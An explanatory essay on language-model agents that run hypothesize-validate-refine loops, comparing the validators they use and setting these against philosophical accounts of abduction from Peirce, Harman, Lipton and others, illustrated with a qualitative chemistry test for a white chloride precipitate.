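# Hypothesize-validate-refine loops as a test of abductive reasoning in language-model scientific agents

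## How a hypothesis loop works

A hypothesis loop is a procedure in which a program built on a language model proposes an explanation for an observation, checks it, revises it in light of the result, and repeats. Researchers have built such loops to carry out parts of scientific work in chemistry, materials science, biology and machine learning. Abduction is philosophers' term for reasoning from a puzzling observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. A hypothesis loop looks much like abduction followed by testing. Whether it really is depends on which component performs each step, so this section describes the components first.

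A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how text continues. It computes a probability distribution over the next token (a word or a piece of one), draws a token from it, and repeats the process for the next token (Zhang, Khan and colleagues, 2025, *Advancing the Scientific Method with Large Language Models*). Everything a model contributes to a hypothesis loop, including conjectures, choices of experiment and statements of confidence, is text generated this way.

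An agent is a language model that runs repeatedly with tools, so that it can act, observe the results and act again. The scaffold is the program around the model that formats the prompts, routes the tool calls and determines when to stop. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) expresses this division as a formula, which in simplified notation is π(a | s) = f(m(a | s), c(a | s)). Here a is the agent's next action, which may be a tool call, a stretch of reasoning or a final answer, and s is the task prompt and everything that has happened so far. The agent's overall tendency to act, π, depends on both the model's tendencies, m, and the scaffold's, c. The trace is the written record of the agent's reasoning, tool calls and results. The validator is whatever in the loop decides whether a hypothesis has passed its check.

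Deduction derives what must be true if the premises are true. If all swans are white and this bird is a swan, then this bird is white. Induction tests a general claim against cases. Ninety-nine white swans support the claim that all swans are white, and a black one overturns it. Abduction proposes an explanation for an observation, such as a leaking pipe to explain a wet floor. These examples come from the survey *From Reasoning to Learning* (He and Chen, 2025), which follows the philosopher Charles Peirce in assigning abduction to generating hypotheses, deduction to applying them and induction to validating them.

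### The steps

Systems differ in how finely they divide the work. *Autonomous Agents for Scientific Discovery* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2025) describes three phases: hypothesis discovery, experimental design and execution, and the analysis and refinement of results. Dividing the loop into seven steps makes it easier to see which work the model does and which the scaffold does.

1. Observation. The scaffold assembles the first prompt from the task, the data that need explaining and descriptions of the tools. The model takes this text as its input.
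2. Candidate hypotheses. The model writes one or more explanations. The scaffold may demand several and store each under its own label, or it may do nothing at all. The hypotheses actually under consideration form the candidate set, which may not include the true one.
3. Predictions. The model works out what each hypothesis implies for observations that nobody has made yet. Some scaffolds keep a field for the prediction in the record of each hypothesis. Others leave it to the model whether to predict anything.
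4. Test. The model chooses a test and writes the request, for instance a command to heat a sample. The scaffold passes the request to an instrument, simulator or other program and adds the result to the trace.
5. Verdict. The validator compares the result with the prediction. Where the comparison is mechanical, say one number against another, the scaffold can make it. Otherwise the model reads the result and writes down whether the hypothesis passed.
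6. Revision. The model keeps the hypothesis, amends it, drops it or writes a new one. The scaffold carries the trace forward into the next prompt, so that earlier failures remain in view, and it may reject some changes.
7. Stopping rule. The scaffold ends the loop after a set number of rounds, when time runs out, or when the model submits a final answer. In the last case the model's own estimate that its hypothesis is right, its self-assessed confidence, may in effect decide when the inquiry is over.

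The steps are less clearly separated in real traces. In ReAct, a common scaffold design, the model writes its reasoning and tool calls in a single stream of text, so one message can contain a hypothesis, a prediction and a request for a test. The scaffold runs the tools and stops the loop, but it doesn't require the model to make a prediction before the test.

### Three kinds of validator

An experiment is the most familiar validator. Its result depends on the sample, not on how the hypothesis is worded. A simulator is cheaper, but it tests a hypothesis only against its own equations, so a hypothesis can pass in simulation and still be false in the laboratory.

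Held-out data are observations that the agent did not have when it formed its hypothesis. The scaffold hides part of a data set, the model commits to a rule, and the scaffold tests the rule's predictions against the hidden part. This check also takes little effort, since somebody has already collected the data. But it weakens each time the agent receives a score and tries again, because the agent can use the scores to fit later hypotheses to the hidden data.

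The remaining option is the model's own judgement. The scaffold prompts the same model, or a second copy of it, to look for faults in the hypothesis and write a verdict or a probability. This needs no apparatus and can be used even where no experiment is feasible, which partly explains its popularity.

Experiments, simulators and held-out data are all outside checks because the verdict depends on something the model did not write. Zhou and colleagues make much the same distinction, listing methods of automatic self-correction separately from methods that rely on external evaluation. The distinction can be less clear in a running system, because the model often interprets the experiment's result. If a thermometer shows 80 degrees and the model writes that this confirms a prediction of 60, the model's judgement has determined the verdict even though the loop contains an experiment.

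### A white precipitate

A standard exercise in introductory chemistry shows why the choice matters. A colourless solution contains one unknown metal ion, an electrically charged form of a metal. Adding a little dilute hydrochloric acid produces a white precipitate, a solid that separates from the liquid. The candidates are silver, lead and mercury(I), a form of mercury in which two atoms share a double positive charge, because each forms a white chloride that dissolves poorly in cold water.

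He and Chen define hypothesis generation as finding an h such that h ⊨ (o₁ ∧ o₂ ∧ … ∧ oₙ), meaning that the hypothesis logically entails every observation. Given ordinary background chemistry, all three candidates meet this condition, since any of them would produce the white solid. Two further tests separate the candidates.

| Ion in the solution | White solid | In hot water | With ammonia solution |
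|---|---|---|---|
| Silver | Silver chloride | Stays | Dissolves |
| Lead | Lead chloride | Dissolves | Stays white |
| Mercury(I) | Mercury(I) chloride | Stays | Darkens |

Suppose that the solution in fact contains mercury(I), and that the model has listed all three candidates but favours silver.

When the validator is an experiment, the model might start by predicting that ammonia will dissolve the solid if it is silver chloride. It writes a call to the tool that adds reagents, and the scaffold passes the call to the apparatus. The result shows that the solid has darkened. Silver chloride would have dissolved and lead chloride would have stayed white, so the model rejects both hypotheses and changes its answer to mercury(I).

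The choice of ammonia mattered because hot water can rule out lead but cannot distinguish silver from mercury(I). If the model had asked for hot water instead, the solid would have stayed undissolved, as the silver hypothesis implies, and that false hypothesis would have passed a real experiment.

Without the apparatus, the scaffold sends the model's answer back to it with a request to check the reasoning. The model writes that silver ions form a white, insoluble chloride, that the acid produced a white solid, and that the answer is therefore consistent with the evidence. Each step is true, but would be equally true if the metal were lead or mercury(I). The model may raise its stated confidence from 0.6 to 0.9, although it has received no new evidence.

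Rereading can catch an error that conflicts with information the model already has. If the first answer had been barium, for example, a second look could have ruled it out, because barium chloride dissolves readily in water. But rereading cannot supply the missing observation, and experiments on self-correction have found that models often fail to repair their reasoning without outside feedback.

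Ríos-García and colleagues built a simulated laboratory for problems of this type. It gives an agent an unknown solution and tools for adding reagents, heating, centrifuging, measuring acidity, running flame tests and observing colours and precipitates. The program computes each observation from thermodynamic data, so an agent can try sequences of reagents that nobody scripted. The easiest version has three to five possible ions with distinct chemistry, while the hardest has fifteen or more, some with overlapping reactions, and a limited sample that redundant tests would waste. At the end, the agent submits a list of ions, which the environment marks right or wrong.

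### From DENDRAL to the research agents of 2026

Programs that generate and eliminate hypotheses are much older than language models. Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993), in *DENDRAL*, date the first prototype of the program of that name to 1965. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg wanted a way to identify unknown compounds on Mars, and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum wanted a real scientific problem for studying hypothesis formation. They settled on mass spectrometry, which breaks molecules into fragments and sorts the fragments by mass. The chemist then has to infer which molecule would have produced those fragments.

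*Heuristic DENDRAL*, by Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum, describes a later version with five parts. One part reads the spectrum and lists chemical groups that must or must not be in the molecule. Another picks out the significant peaks. A generator then enumerates every structure that fits these constraints, a predictor estimates the spectrum each structure would give, and an evaluation function ranks the structures by how closely the predicted spectrum matches the measured one. For 3-octanone, there are 698 chemically stable ring-free structures with the right atoms. The constraints from the spectrum cut these to three, including the correct one.

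The program already had most of the loop, including an outside check, since its ranking depended on a measured spectrum. But it relied on people for revision. When a test run failed, chemists studied the output and the programmers changed the rules. Buchanan and colleagues also concede that the program could miss the right structure because its rules were rules of thumb. Every hypothesis had to be a molecular graph, atoms joined by bonds, and Lindsay and colleagues call this uniform notation an important limit on the method's range. A language model avoids that limit by writing its hypotheses in ordinary language, but it has no generator that can run through all the possibilities, so nobody can be sure what its candidate set leaves out.

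The terminology was unsettled even then. In *Toward an Understanding of Information Processes of Scientific Inference*, Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum (1969) say that the program solves problems of "scientific induction", which a follower of Peirce would have called abduction.

Two methods from 2023 brought the loop to language models, though neither was designed specifically for science. In Self-Refine, by Madaan and colleagues, a single model writes an answer, critiques it, and rewrites it, for as many rounds as the scaffold allows. The model's own judgement is the only validator. Reflexion, by Shinn and colleagues, adds a memory. The agent attempts a task, an evaluator reports how the attempt went, the model writes a short note on what went wrong, and the scaffold adds that note to the prompt for the next attempt. The evaluator can be an outside check, such as a game environment that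 registers success or failure, or, for programming tasks, a set of tests that the model wrote itself. Running those tests does check the code, but incorrect code can still pass if the tests are wrong.

The research agents of 2025 and 2026 include literature searches, data analysis and experiments in such loops. The AI Scientist, which Sakana AI helped develop, takes a broad topic in machine learning, generates ideas, filters out those that are not novel, runs experiments in code and writes a paper. It then reviews the paper itself, so it combines an outside check with a model's judgement. The system's developers submitted three of its papers to a 2025 conference workshop, which accepted one, according to Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*. Other systems use more formal hypotheses. *EvoSCM* (2026) keeps a population of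 structural causal models, which state explicitly which variables depend on which, and checks each revised model against all the evidence so far.

The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, a scaffold from the University of Tokyo, records every step, so it shows the division of labour unusually clearly. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, tested it mainly with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The agent had to find out which crystal structures are favoured for a family of compounds in a fixed simulator of atomic forces, and why.

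When the model proposes a hypothesis, it states a probability that the hypothesis is true and gives a reason. It then runs simulations, attaches the results as evidence and states a new probability. The scaffold accepts the verdict "supported" only at a probability of 0.8 or more and "refuted" only at 0.2 or less. It requires the model to shelve any hypothesis it cannot test further and to give a reason. It also prevents the model from refining or merging hypotheses that have neither evidence nor a verdict. The run ends when the model has made no tool call for three consecutive rounds, each of up to 80 model turns. In one run on a family of oxides, the agent worked through sixteen hypotheses and merged the surviving ones into a final rule with a stated probability of 0.97.

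The model did revise its hypotheses in work on another family of oxides. It proposed a textbook electronic mechanism at 0.50 and lowered it to 0.14 after testing. It then proposed a refined version at 0.58, which fell to 0.18. Because both failed, the search moved towards a different electronic effect, which remained in the final rule.

This system uses all three kinds of validator. The simulations are an outside check, but they test the rules against the simulator's behaviour, and Takahara and Mizoguchi leave open how far the rules hold for real materials. As a held-out test, the final rules also had to predict the preferred structures of compounds that the agent had not examined when it formed the rules. Between these checks, the model itself assigns the probabilities, with no formula to derive them from the evidence. The scaffold can verify that a probability has reached 0.8, but not that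 the evidence warrants it. A simulation result can change the probability only if the agent certifies it as trustworthy, and the scaffold does not check that judgment. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest replacing this self-assessment with programmed checks where the tests permit, or adding an independent agent to audit the evidence.

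## Two meanings of abduction: proposing a hypothesis and accepting one

A model working under the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol proposes a hypothesis for simulation and, some rounds later, may declare it supported. Philosophers have used the word "abduction" for both acts. Peirce, who coined the term, used it mainly for proposing hypotheses. Most philosophers now use it for accepting them, often calling this "inference to the best explanation", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) covers Peirce's sense in a supplement. An agent may be good at proposing hypotheses and bad at deciding which to accept, so whether its loop performs abduction depends on which act the word refers to.

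### Peirce's schema

Peirce changed his account of abduction several times over a career of more than fifty years. In his early writings it was a rearranged syllogism. For example, someone who knows that every bean in a certain bag is white, and finds a few white beans on the table, infers by abduction that they came from the bag, as Yu and Zenker (2017) explain in *Peirce Knew Why Abduction Isn't IBE*. By 1902 Peirce thought that he had made too much of syllogisms. The version that philosophers now quote is from the part of his 1903 Harvard lectures headed *Abduction and Perceptual Judgments* (*Collected Papers*, paragraph 5.189). Its three lines apply to the white precipitate as follows.

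1. "The surprising fact, C, is observed." Here C is the white solid that appeared when the acid went in.
2. "But if A were true, C would be a matter of course." Let A be the hypothesis that the solution contains silver. Anyone who already believed A would have expected C.
3. "Hence, there is reason to suspect that A is true." This falls well short of concluding that the solution contains silver. It gives silver a place among the suspects.

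The same three lines work just as well with lead or mercury(I) in place of silver, although the solution contains only one metal. Dellsén (2024), in *Abductive Reasoning in Science*, makes the same point with an example from the history of chemistry. A burning object goes out in a vacuum. Lavoisier's theory, on which burning combines a substance with oxygen, makes this a matter of course. So does the older theory that burning releases phlogiston into the surrounding air, since a vacuum contains no air to receive it. The theories contradict each other, yet the schema supports suspecting both. Dellsén takes this as a sign that Peirce did not intend the schema as a rule for deciding what to believe.

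Peirce required the fact to be surprising because an observation that fulfils an expectation strengthens the habits of thought behind it but "teaches us nothing new" (manuscript of *Lowell Lecture VII*, 1903). A surprising observation disturbs those habits and creates a need for an idea that connects it with past experience. By this standard the classroom exercise is a weak example, because a student who adds acid to an unknown solution half expects a white solid. If the bottle had been labelled "sodium nitrate", the acid should have produced no visible change, and the solid would have needed an explanation.

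### One stage of inquiry

In Peirce's mature account, abduction, deduction and induction are successive stages of a single scientific inquiry. Induction here means testing predictions, which need not involve generalising from many cases.

In the precipitate example, abduction ends when the model lists silver as a candidate. Working out that ammonia would dissolve silver chloride is deduction, and adding the ammonia and comparing the result with the prediction is induction. In Peirce's terms, a complete hypothesis loop is an inquiry, and only the step that produces candidates is abduction. Mohammadian, in *Abduction*, quotes Peirce's remark that abduction "commits us to nothing" and merely places a hypothesis on the "docket of cases to be tried".

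Revising a hypothesis can start the cycle again. When ammonia darkened the solid instead of dissolving it, the result was itself a surprising fact, and more clearly so than the original precipitate, because the model had recorded its prediction. If the model now proposes mercury(I) for the first time, it performs a second abduction. If mercury(I) was already on its list, the model has only eliminated the rivals.

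The division matters for reading test scores because an agent gets full marks for naming the right ion whether it did well at abduction or at induction. It may have guessed the ion at once and tested it carelessly, which shows good abduction, or reached it only after careful tests ruled out a string of poor guesses, which shows good induction.

### Where the hypothesis comes from

Peirce called abduction the only logical operation that "introduces any new idea". In 1958 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that the schema cannot support this claim. Silver first appears in the second line, the premise that silver would make the white solid a matter of course. Anyone who can write that line has already thought of silver, so the idea did not come from the step from the premises to the conclusion. The conclusion adds only that silver is worth suspecting. Igor Douven endorses the objection in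 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction*.

Peirce had noticed the same thing, remarking directly after the schema that nobody can conjecture A until its "entire content is already present in the premiss". A few paragraphs later he argues that reasoning differs from perception because we control it, and that self-control can only hold things back and "originates nothing". New ideas must therefore arrive earlier, in a first suggestion that he compares to perceiving. If so, the schema describes how a reasoner checks an idea that came from elsewhere.

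Mohammadian's *Beyond the Instinct-Inference Dichotomy* reviews how defenders of the generative reading (that abduction is the process of forming hypotheses) have tried to answer Frankfurt. Douglas Anderson replied that the hypothesis may occur to someone in the premise and the conclusion at the same moment, so that the premise comes first logically but not in time. This weakens Frankfurt's claim that the reasoner must have invented the hypothesis beforehand, but still allows that the reasoner might have. It also does not answer Michael Hoffmann's more damaging objection that the schema relates a hypothesis to a fact but does not describe how anyone arrives at the hypothesis. For example, someone could know that gravity would explain the falling apple without knowing how Newton came to think of gravity.

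Peirce's answer to that question was instinct. A physicist could in principle attribute a strange result to the positions of the planets, or to a magic word the dowager empress of China had spoken a year before. Peirce wrote that trillions of such hypotheses are possible, yet physicists come close to the right one within about a dozen guesses. He credited this to insight, a faculty that is wrong more often than right but does far better than chance. He thought it had evolved because ancestors who guessed badly about their surroundings did not survive.

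This answer conflicts with Peirce's view of reasoning. He held that reasoning is deliberate and self-controlled, but also that people can give no exact reason for their best guesses. If generating a hypothesis is instinctive, it is hard to see how it can also be an inference.

Tomis Kapitan accepted the consequence, arguing in *The Commens Encyclopedia* (2000), a reference work on Peirce, that generating hypotheses "is not inferential at all". He held that choosing which hypothesis to examine is a practical inference, about what to do. *Integrating Abduction and Inference to the Best Explanation* (Shaffer, 2022) sets out one of Kapitan's reconstructions, which adds to the schema the premise that the hypothesis is more economical than the competitors anyone has thought of. In this reconstruction, it follows that the hypothesis is more plausible than those competitors, and therefore that anyone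 who wants an explanation should examine it further. Kapitan thought that such reasoning, when correct, is deductively valid, so he rejected Peirce's claim that abduction is a third kind of inference alongside deduction and induction.

### Judging a hypothesis worth pursuing

One way to keep abduction as a kind of reasoning is to give up the claim that it creates hypotheses, an option Frankfurt himself considered. Several passages in Peirce suggest that abduction is the adoption of a hypothesis as a candidate for investigation, which would make it a filter between the ideas people have and the ones they test.

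Frankfurt rejected the filter because it lets too many hypotheses through, since infinitely many may account for a given fact. Douven thinks this objection may require too little of a hypothesis, because a hypothesis can entail a fact without explaining it. If "a matter of course" means that the hypothesis explains the fact satisfactorily, perhaps only a handful will pass. Douven leaves it to Peirce scholars to decide whether Peirce meant that.

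Daniel McKaughan and others have developed the filter into what McKaughan calls the pursuitworthiness interpretation. It draws on Peirce's idea of the economy of research, which holds that an inquirer should rank hypotheses before testing any, because testing takes money, time and effort. Mohammadian illustrates this with the discovery of the cosmic microwave background, faint radiation left over from the early universe. In 1964 and 1965 the radio astronomers Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson picked up a signal of about 3.5 degrees above absolute zero even when they pointed their antenna at dark sky. They suspected New York City, pigeons nesting in the antenna, and a recent atomic test. New York was the easiest hypothesis to check, though that didn't make it the most probable. They only had to turn the antenna towards the city, whereas checking the pigeons meant evicting them and cleaning up,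 and checking the atomic test meant observing for a long time to see whether the signal faded.

Ranking of this kind follows rules and is under the reasoner's control, so it meets Peirce's standard for an inference. But it fits the schema poorly because the three lines contain no premise about cost. The schema also allows silly hypotheses. For example, if someone were going to receive a million dollars for writing a paper, their writing it would be a matter of course, but nobody would think the hypothesis worth investigating for that reason alone.

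Mohammadian concludes that both readings are incomplete and that Peirce's abduction has two phases, an instinctive one that generates hypotheses and a rule-governed one that ranks them. Yu and Zenker disagree, arguing that only generating hypotheses is abduction in Peirce's sense. The textual dispute may have no clear answer because Peirce changed his mind so often, but it matters less for judging an agent than it seems. Generative abduction, in a sense close to what both camps mean, is proposing a hypothesis that would explain a surprising observation and so deserves testing. The person or program that proposes the hypothesis has to treat it as a candidate rather than a finding.

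### Inference to the best explanation

Gilbert Harman named the other kind of abduction in a short 1965 paper. The paper was mainly about enumerative induction, the step from "all observed As are Bs" to "all As are Bs". Harman argued that this step is warranted only when the generalisation is the best explanation of the observations. *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation*, a chapter in a book on how scientists interpret experiments, describes the passage that later philosophers took up as little more than preparation for that argument.

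Harman observes that several hypotheses will usually explain the same evidence, so a reasoner must be able to reject the others before accepting one. The reasoner infers that a hypothesis is true from the premise that it explains the evidence better than any rival would. Harman says one explanation might be better than another because, for example, it is simpler, explains more, or is less ad hoc, but he leaves the details open.

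Harman's inference to the best explanation adds a comparison among rival hypotheses to Peirce's schema and draws a much stronger conclusion. Harman nonetheless wrote that his inference corresponded approximately to what others had called abduction, and both ideas have gone by that name ever since. McAuliffe (2015) argues in *How did Abduction Get Confused with Inference to the Best Explanation?* that the two were never proper synonyms and that Peirce is not to blame for the confusion.

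Calzavarini and Cevolani (2022), in *Abductive reasoning in cognitive neuroscience*, call proposing a hypothesis weak abduction and accepting one strong abduction. They study "reverse inference", in which a researcher infers a particular mental process from activity in some part of the brain. The inference is logically invalid, because other processes might produce the same activity. In its weak form, it is a strategy for discovery and the activity is a reason to investigate the process, while in its strong form, the activity is taken as justification for believing that the process occurred. Researchers may word both forms identically and differ only in what they do next.

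In a book first published in 1991, Peter Lipton combined proposing and accepting hypotheses in one account, much as some benchmarks for language models now do. In Lipton's first stage, the reasoner generates a limited set of competing explanations. In the second, the reasoner infers the best of them, which for Lipton means the one that would provide the most understanding if it were true. Explanatory considerations guide both stages. One of his favourite examples is Ignaz Semmelweis's research into why more women died of childbed fever in one maternity ward of a Vienna hospital than in another. Diet was similar in the two wards, so it could not explain the difference and was eliminated before any close comparison of the remaining candidates. Shaffer divides the work into three parts: establishing that a hypothesis is a possible explanation, choosing which possibilities to pursue, and inferring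 which explanation is best once evidence has come in.

Textbooks reduce strong abduction to a single rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia labels ABD1: given evidence E and candidate explanations H₁ to Hₙ, infer that the candidate that best explains E is true. Like Lipton's second stage, the rule applies only after the candidates have been proposed.

### The best of a bad lot

Bas van Fraassen objected in 1989 that this rule can only choose among hypotheses that somebody has thought of, so the winner may be "the best of a bad lot". Even a reasoner who compares explanations perfectly cannot choose the true one if it is not among the candidates.

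Suppose the white solid is mercury(I) chloride, as before, but the model has listed only silver and lead. The hot-water test rules out lead, so silver is clearly the better explanation, and ABD1 allows the false conclusion that the solution contains silver. Adding mercury(I) would still leave the list incomplete, because thallium(I), which introductory exercises omit, also forms a white chloride that dissolves poorly in cold water.

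Scientists have been in the same position. Dellsén cites nineteenth-century theories of heredity by Charles Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann, all of which were false. The chromosome theory that replaced them did not appear until the early twentieth century, so even a careful comparison of the theories available in 1890 could not have produced the right one.

Adding a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above", ensures that the candidate set contains a true hypothesis. But the catch-all makes no testable predictions, because "neither silver nor lead" implies nothing definite about what ammonia will do to the solid. As an explanation, it would also be worse than almost any specific hypothesis. It may still be useful as a reminder that some probability belongs outside the list.

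Lipton replied that scientists judge candidate explanations against background theories, which must be mostly true for those judgements to be reliable. Scientists reached these theories through earlier rounds of generating and choosing hypotheses. So anyone who grants that scientists compare explanations reliably must also grant that they are fairly good at generating true hypotheses. Dellsén objects that scientists can rank theories correctly in light of false background beliefs, just as a logician can reason flawlessly from false premises. In the early twentieth century, most geologists rejected Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift, partly because the accepted geophysics made such movement seem impossible. Their ranking was reasonable given that geophysics, even though it favoured the false theory.

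Alan Musgrave and Lipton changed the rule by requiring the best explanation also to be good enough in its own right. In the example, this requirement helps only after the right test. Once ammonia darkens the solid, neither silver nor lead explains the result, and a reasoner with any standard should refuse both. But after only the hot-water test, silver explains everything seen so far and would meet the requirement. Dellsén raises the same difficulty about the history of science, since scientists presumably thought the theories they later abandoned were good enough when they accepted them.

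Theo Kuipers instead weakened the conclusion. If one hypothesis explains the evidence better than its rivals, he infers only that it is closer to the truth than they are. The premise and the conclusion are then both comparative, so van Fraassen's objection no longer applies. But people often need more than a comparison. Dellsén points out that governments base climate policy on human-caused warming being very probably true, not just on its being a better theory than its current competitors.

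In Dellsén's own proposal, a hypothesis becomes acceptable gradually, as two kinds of support build up. Evidence accumulates that would be hard to explain equally well with any rival, and repeated attempts to devise a better rival fail. Until then, its being the best available explanation is reason enough to adopt it as a working hypothesis. This seems the most useful of the replies for a hypothesis loop, because it gives an agent a way to respond to a bad lot, which is to keep looking for alternatives after it has a favourite. On this view, a failed search is informative only to the extent that the searcher is good at finding alternatives, so a model that produces the same two metals every time it looks for a third learns little about the solution.

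### Bayes' rule and a bonus for explanation

Van Fraassen also attacked versions of abduction that use probabilities. Bayes' theorem states that

Pr(H | E) = Pr(E | H) × Pr(H) / Pr(E).

Pr(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence. Pr(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis were true, and Pr(E) is the overall probability of the evidence. Bayes' rule requires adopting Pr(H | E) as the new probability of H after E is observed, and the formula has no term for explanation.

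Suppose the model starts with probabilities of 0.5 for silver, 0.3 for lead and 0.2 for mercury(I), and treats these as the only possibilities. All three would produce a white solid, so every likelihood is 1 and seeing the solid leaves the probabilities unchanged. The hot-water result has a likelihood of 0 for lead and 1 for the other two, so lead falls to 0, silver rises to about 0.71 and mercury(I) rises to about 0.29. When ammonia darkens the solid, silver falls to 0 and mercury(I) rises to 1.

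If mercury(I) is missing from the list, the same arithmetic raises the probability of silver to 1 after the hot-water test, making the reasoner certain of a false hypothesis. The darkening then has a probability of zero on every listed candidate, so the formula requires dividing by zero and gives no answer. Assigning probabilities therefore protects against a bad lot only if the reasoner reserves some probability for hypotheses not yet on the list.

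Douven has defended a rule that gives explanation a role of its own. Whichever hypothesis best explains the evidence receives a bonus, and the probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1:

Pr\*(Hⱼ) = [Pr(Hⱼ) × Pr(E | Hⱼ) + f(Hⱼ)] / Σₖ [Pr(Hₖ) × Pr(E | Hₖ) + f(Hₖ)].

Here Pr\* is the new probability, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the hypotheses in the set. The function f equals a positive number b for the best explanation and zero for every other hypothesis. If b were zero, the formula would reduce to Bayes' rule.

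Suppose again that the white solid has formed, and that the model rates silver as the best explanation, perhaps because it is the simplest, so silver receives a bonus of 0.1. Silver's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55, while lead falls to about 0.27 and mercury(I) to about 0.18. Under Bayes' rule the probabilities would not have changed, because all three hypotheses predicted the solid equally well, so the shift towards silver comes entirely from the judgement about which explanation is best.

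Van Fraassen objected that such a reasoner can be made to lose money. A bookmaker who knows the reasoner's rule can offer a series of bets over time that each look fair to the reasoner when offered but together guarantee a loss. Philosophers call this a dynamic Dutch book. Following Bayes' rule avoids it, and van Fraassen concluded that departing from Bayes' rule is irrational.

Douven replies that exposure to an unusual series of bets may be worth accepting for a real advantage. In his computer simulations, artificial agents try to discover the bias of a coin by tossing it repeatedly. Those that use the bonus rule tend to give the true hypothesis a high probability, such as 0.9 or more, sooner than those that use Bayes' rule, but they also more often give a high probability to a false one. Dellsén describes the bonus rule as riskier and doubts that the result carries over to most of science.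 For a coin, the best explanation is the hypothesis closest to the observed frequency. If 681 of 1,000 tosses land heads, and the hypotheses come in steps of ten percentage points, the best explanation is a bias of 70 per cent. Few scientific questions have such a clear measure, and few let an investigator correct an early mistake as easily as by tossing a coin again.

Many philosophers who want explanation to count in judging hypotheses would rather keep Bayes' rule unchanged. Lipton suggested that explanatory considerations help people set their priors and likelihoods. William Roche and Elliott Sober are more sceptical. They argue that once a reasoner has taken the evidence into account, the fact that a hypothesis would explain it adds nothing to the hypothesis's probability. Their argument has drawn many replies.

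Psychological evidence is mixed on whether favoring good explanations makes people's judgments more accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports studies in which people who could think of an explanation for a possible event overestimated how likely the event was, and others in which people greatly overrated simple explanations. But in experiments by Douven and Jonah Schupbach, participants who gave more weight to explanation tended to be more accurate. Whether this extra weight helps seems to depend on the problem, so an agent's preference for a good explanation is not in itself an error, but it needs checking against results.

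### Five conditions

These arguments yield five conditions that researchers can look for in an agent's behaviour, though no single author lists them in this form. Generative abduction requires all five, while inference to the best explanation requires fewer, some in modified form.

| Condition | Generative abduction | Inference to the best explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The observation was unexpected | Needed | Not needed |
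| 2. The hypothesis would make the observation expected | Needed | Must explain it better than rivals do |
| 3. Nobody supplied the hypothesis | Needed | Not needed |
| 4. The agent holds the hypothesis as worth testing | Needed | The agent accepts it as true or probably true |
| 5. Later evidence can displace the hypothesis | Needed | Needed |

The surprise condition comes from the first line of Peirce's schema, but strong abduction does not require it. A person who has seen many grey elephants and no others may infer that all elephants are grey, because this best explains the observations, without ever having been surprised. To check whether a result surprised an agent, researchers need a record of what the agent expected beforehand, which a scaffold can provide by requiring a written prediction.

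The second condition allows for probability. Peirce counted a hypothesis as explanatory if it made the facts very probable. Inference to the best explanation can accept a hypothesis that makes them much less probable. Dellsén imagines a geological theory that gives an earthquake in a particular week a probability of 0.1 per cent, while every rival gives it less than 0.00001 per cent. If the earthquake happens, the theory explains it far better than its rivals do, even though nobody who believed the theory would have expected it.

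The third condition comes from Frankfurt's objection. Since the schema cannot produce a hypothesis, an agent that receives one in its prompt and fills in the remaining lines has not generated a hypothesis. It may still have judged the hypothesis worth pursuing, so the condition does not apply to abduction on the pursuitworthiness interpretation. It also does not apply to ABD1, which takes the candidates as given. The condition does not require the idea to be new to the world. In one of Peirce's examples, he landed in a Turkish province and met a man on horseback under a canopy held by four horsemen. He inferred that the man was the governor, because he could think of no one else who would receive such an honour. Peirce already knew that provinces had governors, but nobody had suggested to him that this man was one.

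The fourth condition separates weak abduction from strong. An agent meets it by writing "silver would explain this, so test for silver". If the agent instead writes "silver explains this, so the answer is silver", it is making an inference to the best explanation. Dellsén's working hypothesis lies between the two, since a scientist can build further research on it without believing it.

Both senses share the fifth condition, because neither is deduction. Adding a premise to a valid deduction never undoes its conclusion, but a new fact can undo an abduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is two men who fell out badly and then went jogging together. The best explanation is that they have made up, until we learn that they are former business partners with money matters to settle.

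The discovery of Neptune meets all five conditions. Astronomers found that Uranus was departing from the orbit Newton's theory predicted, and John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier independently proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. Observers then found the planet. Le Verrier later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit. Nobody found it, and in 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for the irregularity without it.

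## Whether a language model's explanations count as inferences

In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) argue that language models have a stochastic core, meaning that they work by probability and chance, and only appear to perform abduction. On this view, a model could seem to meet all five conditions and still infer nothing, because of how it produces its words.

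### The argument

Their argument comes down to four premises and a conclusion.

1. A language model produces text by sampling likely continuations. It applies no explicit logical rules and does not deliberately test hypotheses.
2. Its training text contains a vast number of human explanations, so it has learned the form that explanations take.
3. It does not check its explanations against the world.
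4. Abductive inference takes more than text in the form of an explanation. It also takes some grasp of what the text means, or some check on whether it is true.
5. Therefore, a language model's output looks like abduction, but the model does not perform abduction.

Floridi and colleagues leave the fourth premise implicit, but the conclusion does not follow without it.

Floridi and colleagues illustrate the argument with imagined answers that a good model might give. A user asks why a car might not start on a cold morning. The model suggests a weak battery, because cold makes batteries less efficient, or thickened oil, which makes the engine harder to turn. It ends by saying that the battery is the most likely cause based on the user's description, although the user has described only the cold. Floridi and colleagues attribute this last sentence to a conversational habit in the training text,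 where people who list possible causes often finish by picking one.

In Floridi and colleagues' other example, Alice finds Bob unconscious on the kitchen floor next to a spilt cup of coffee. The model suggests that he slipped on the coffee and hit his head, or that he fainted and dropped the cup, and it favours slipping. If Bob is diabetic and fainted, the favoured explanation is wrong, and the model has no way to check. Floridi and colleagues say that this answer "clearly shows weak abduction", which is hard to reconcile with their claim that models do no abductive reasoning. They presumably mean that the answer has the form of weak abduction but the process that produced it is not abduction.

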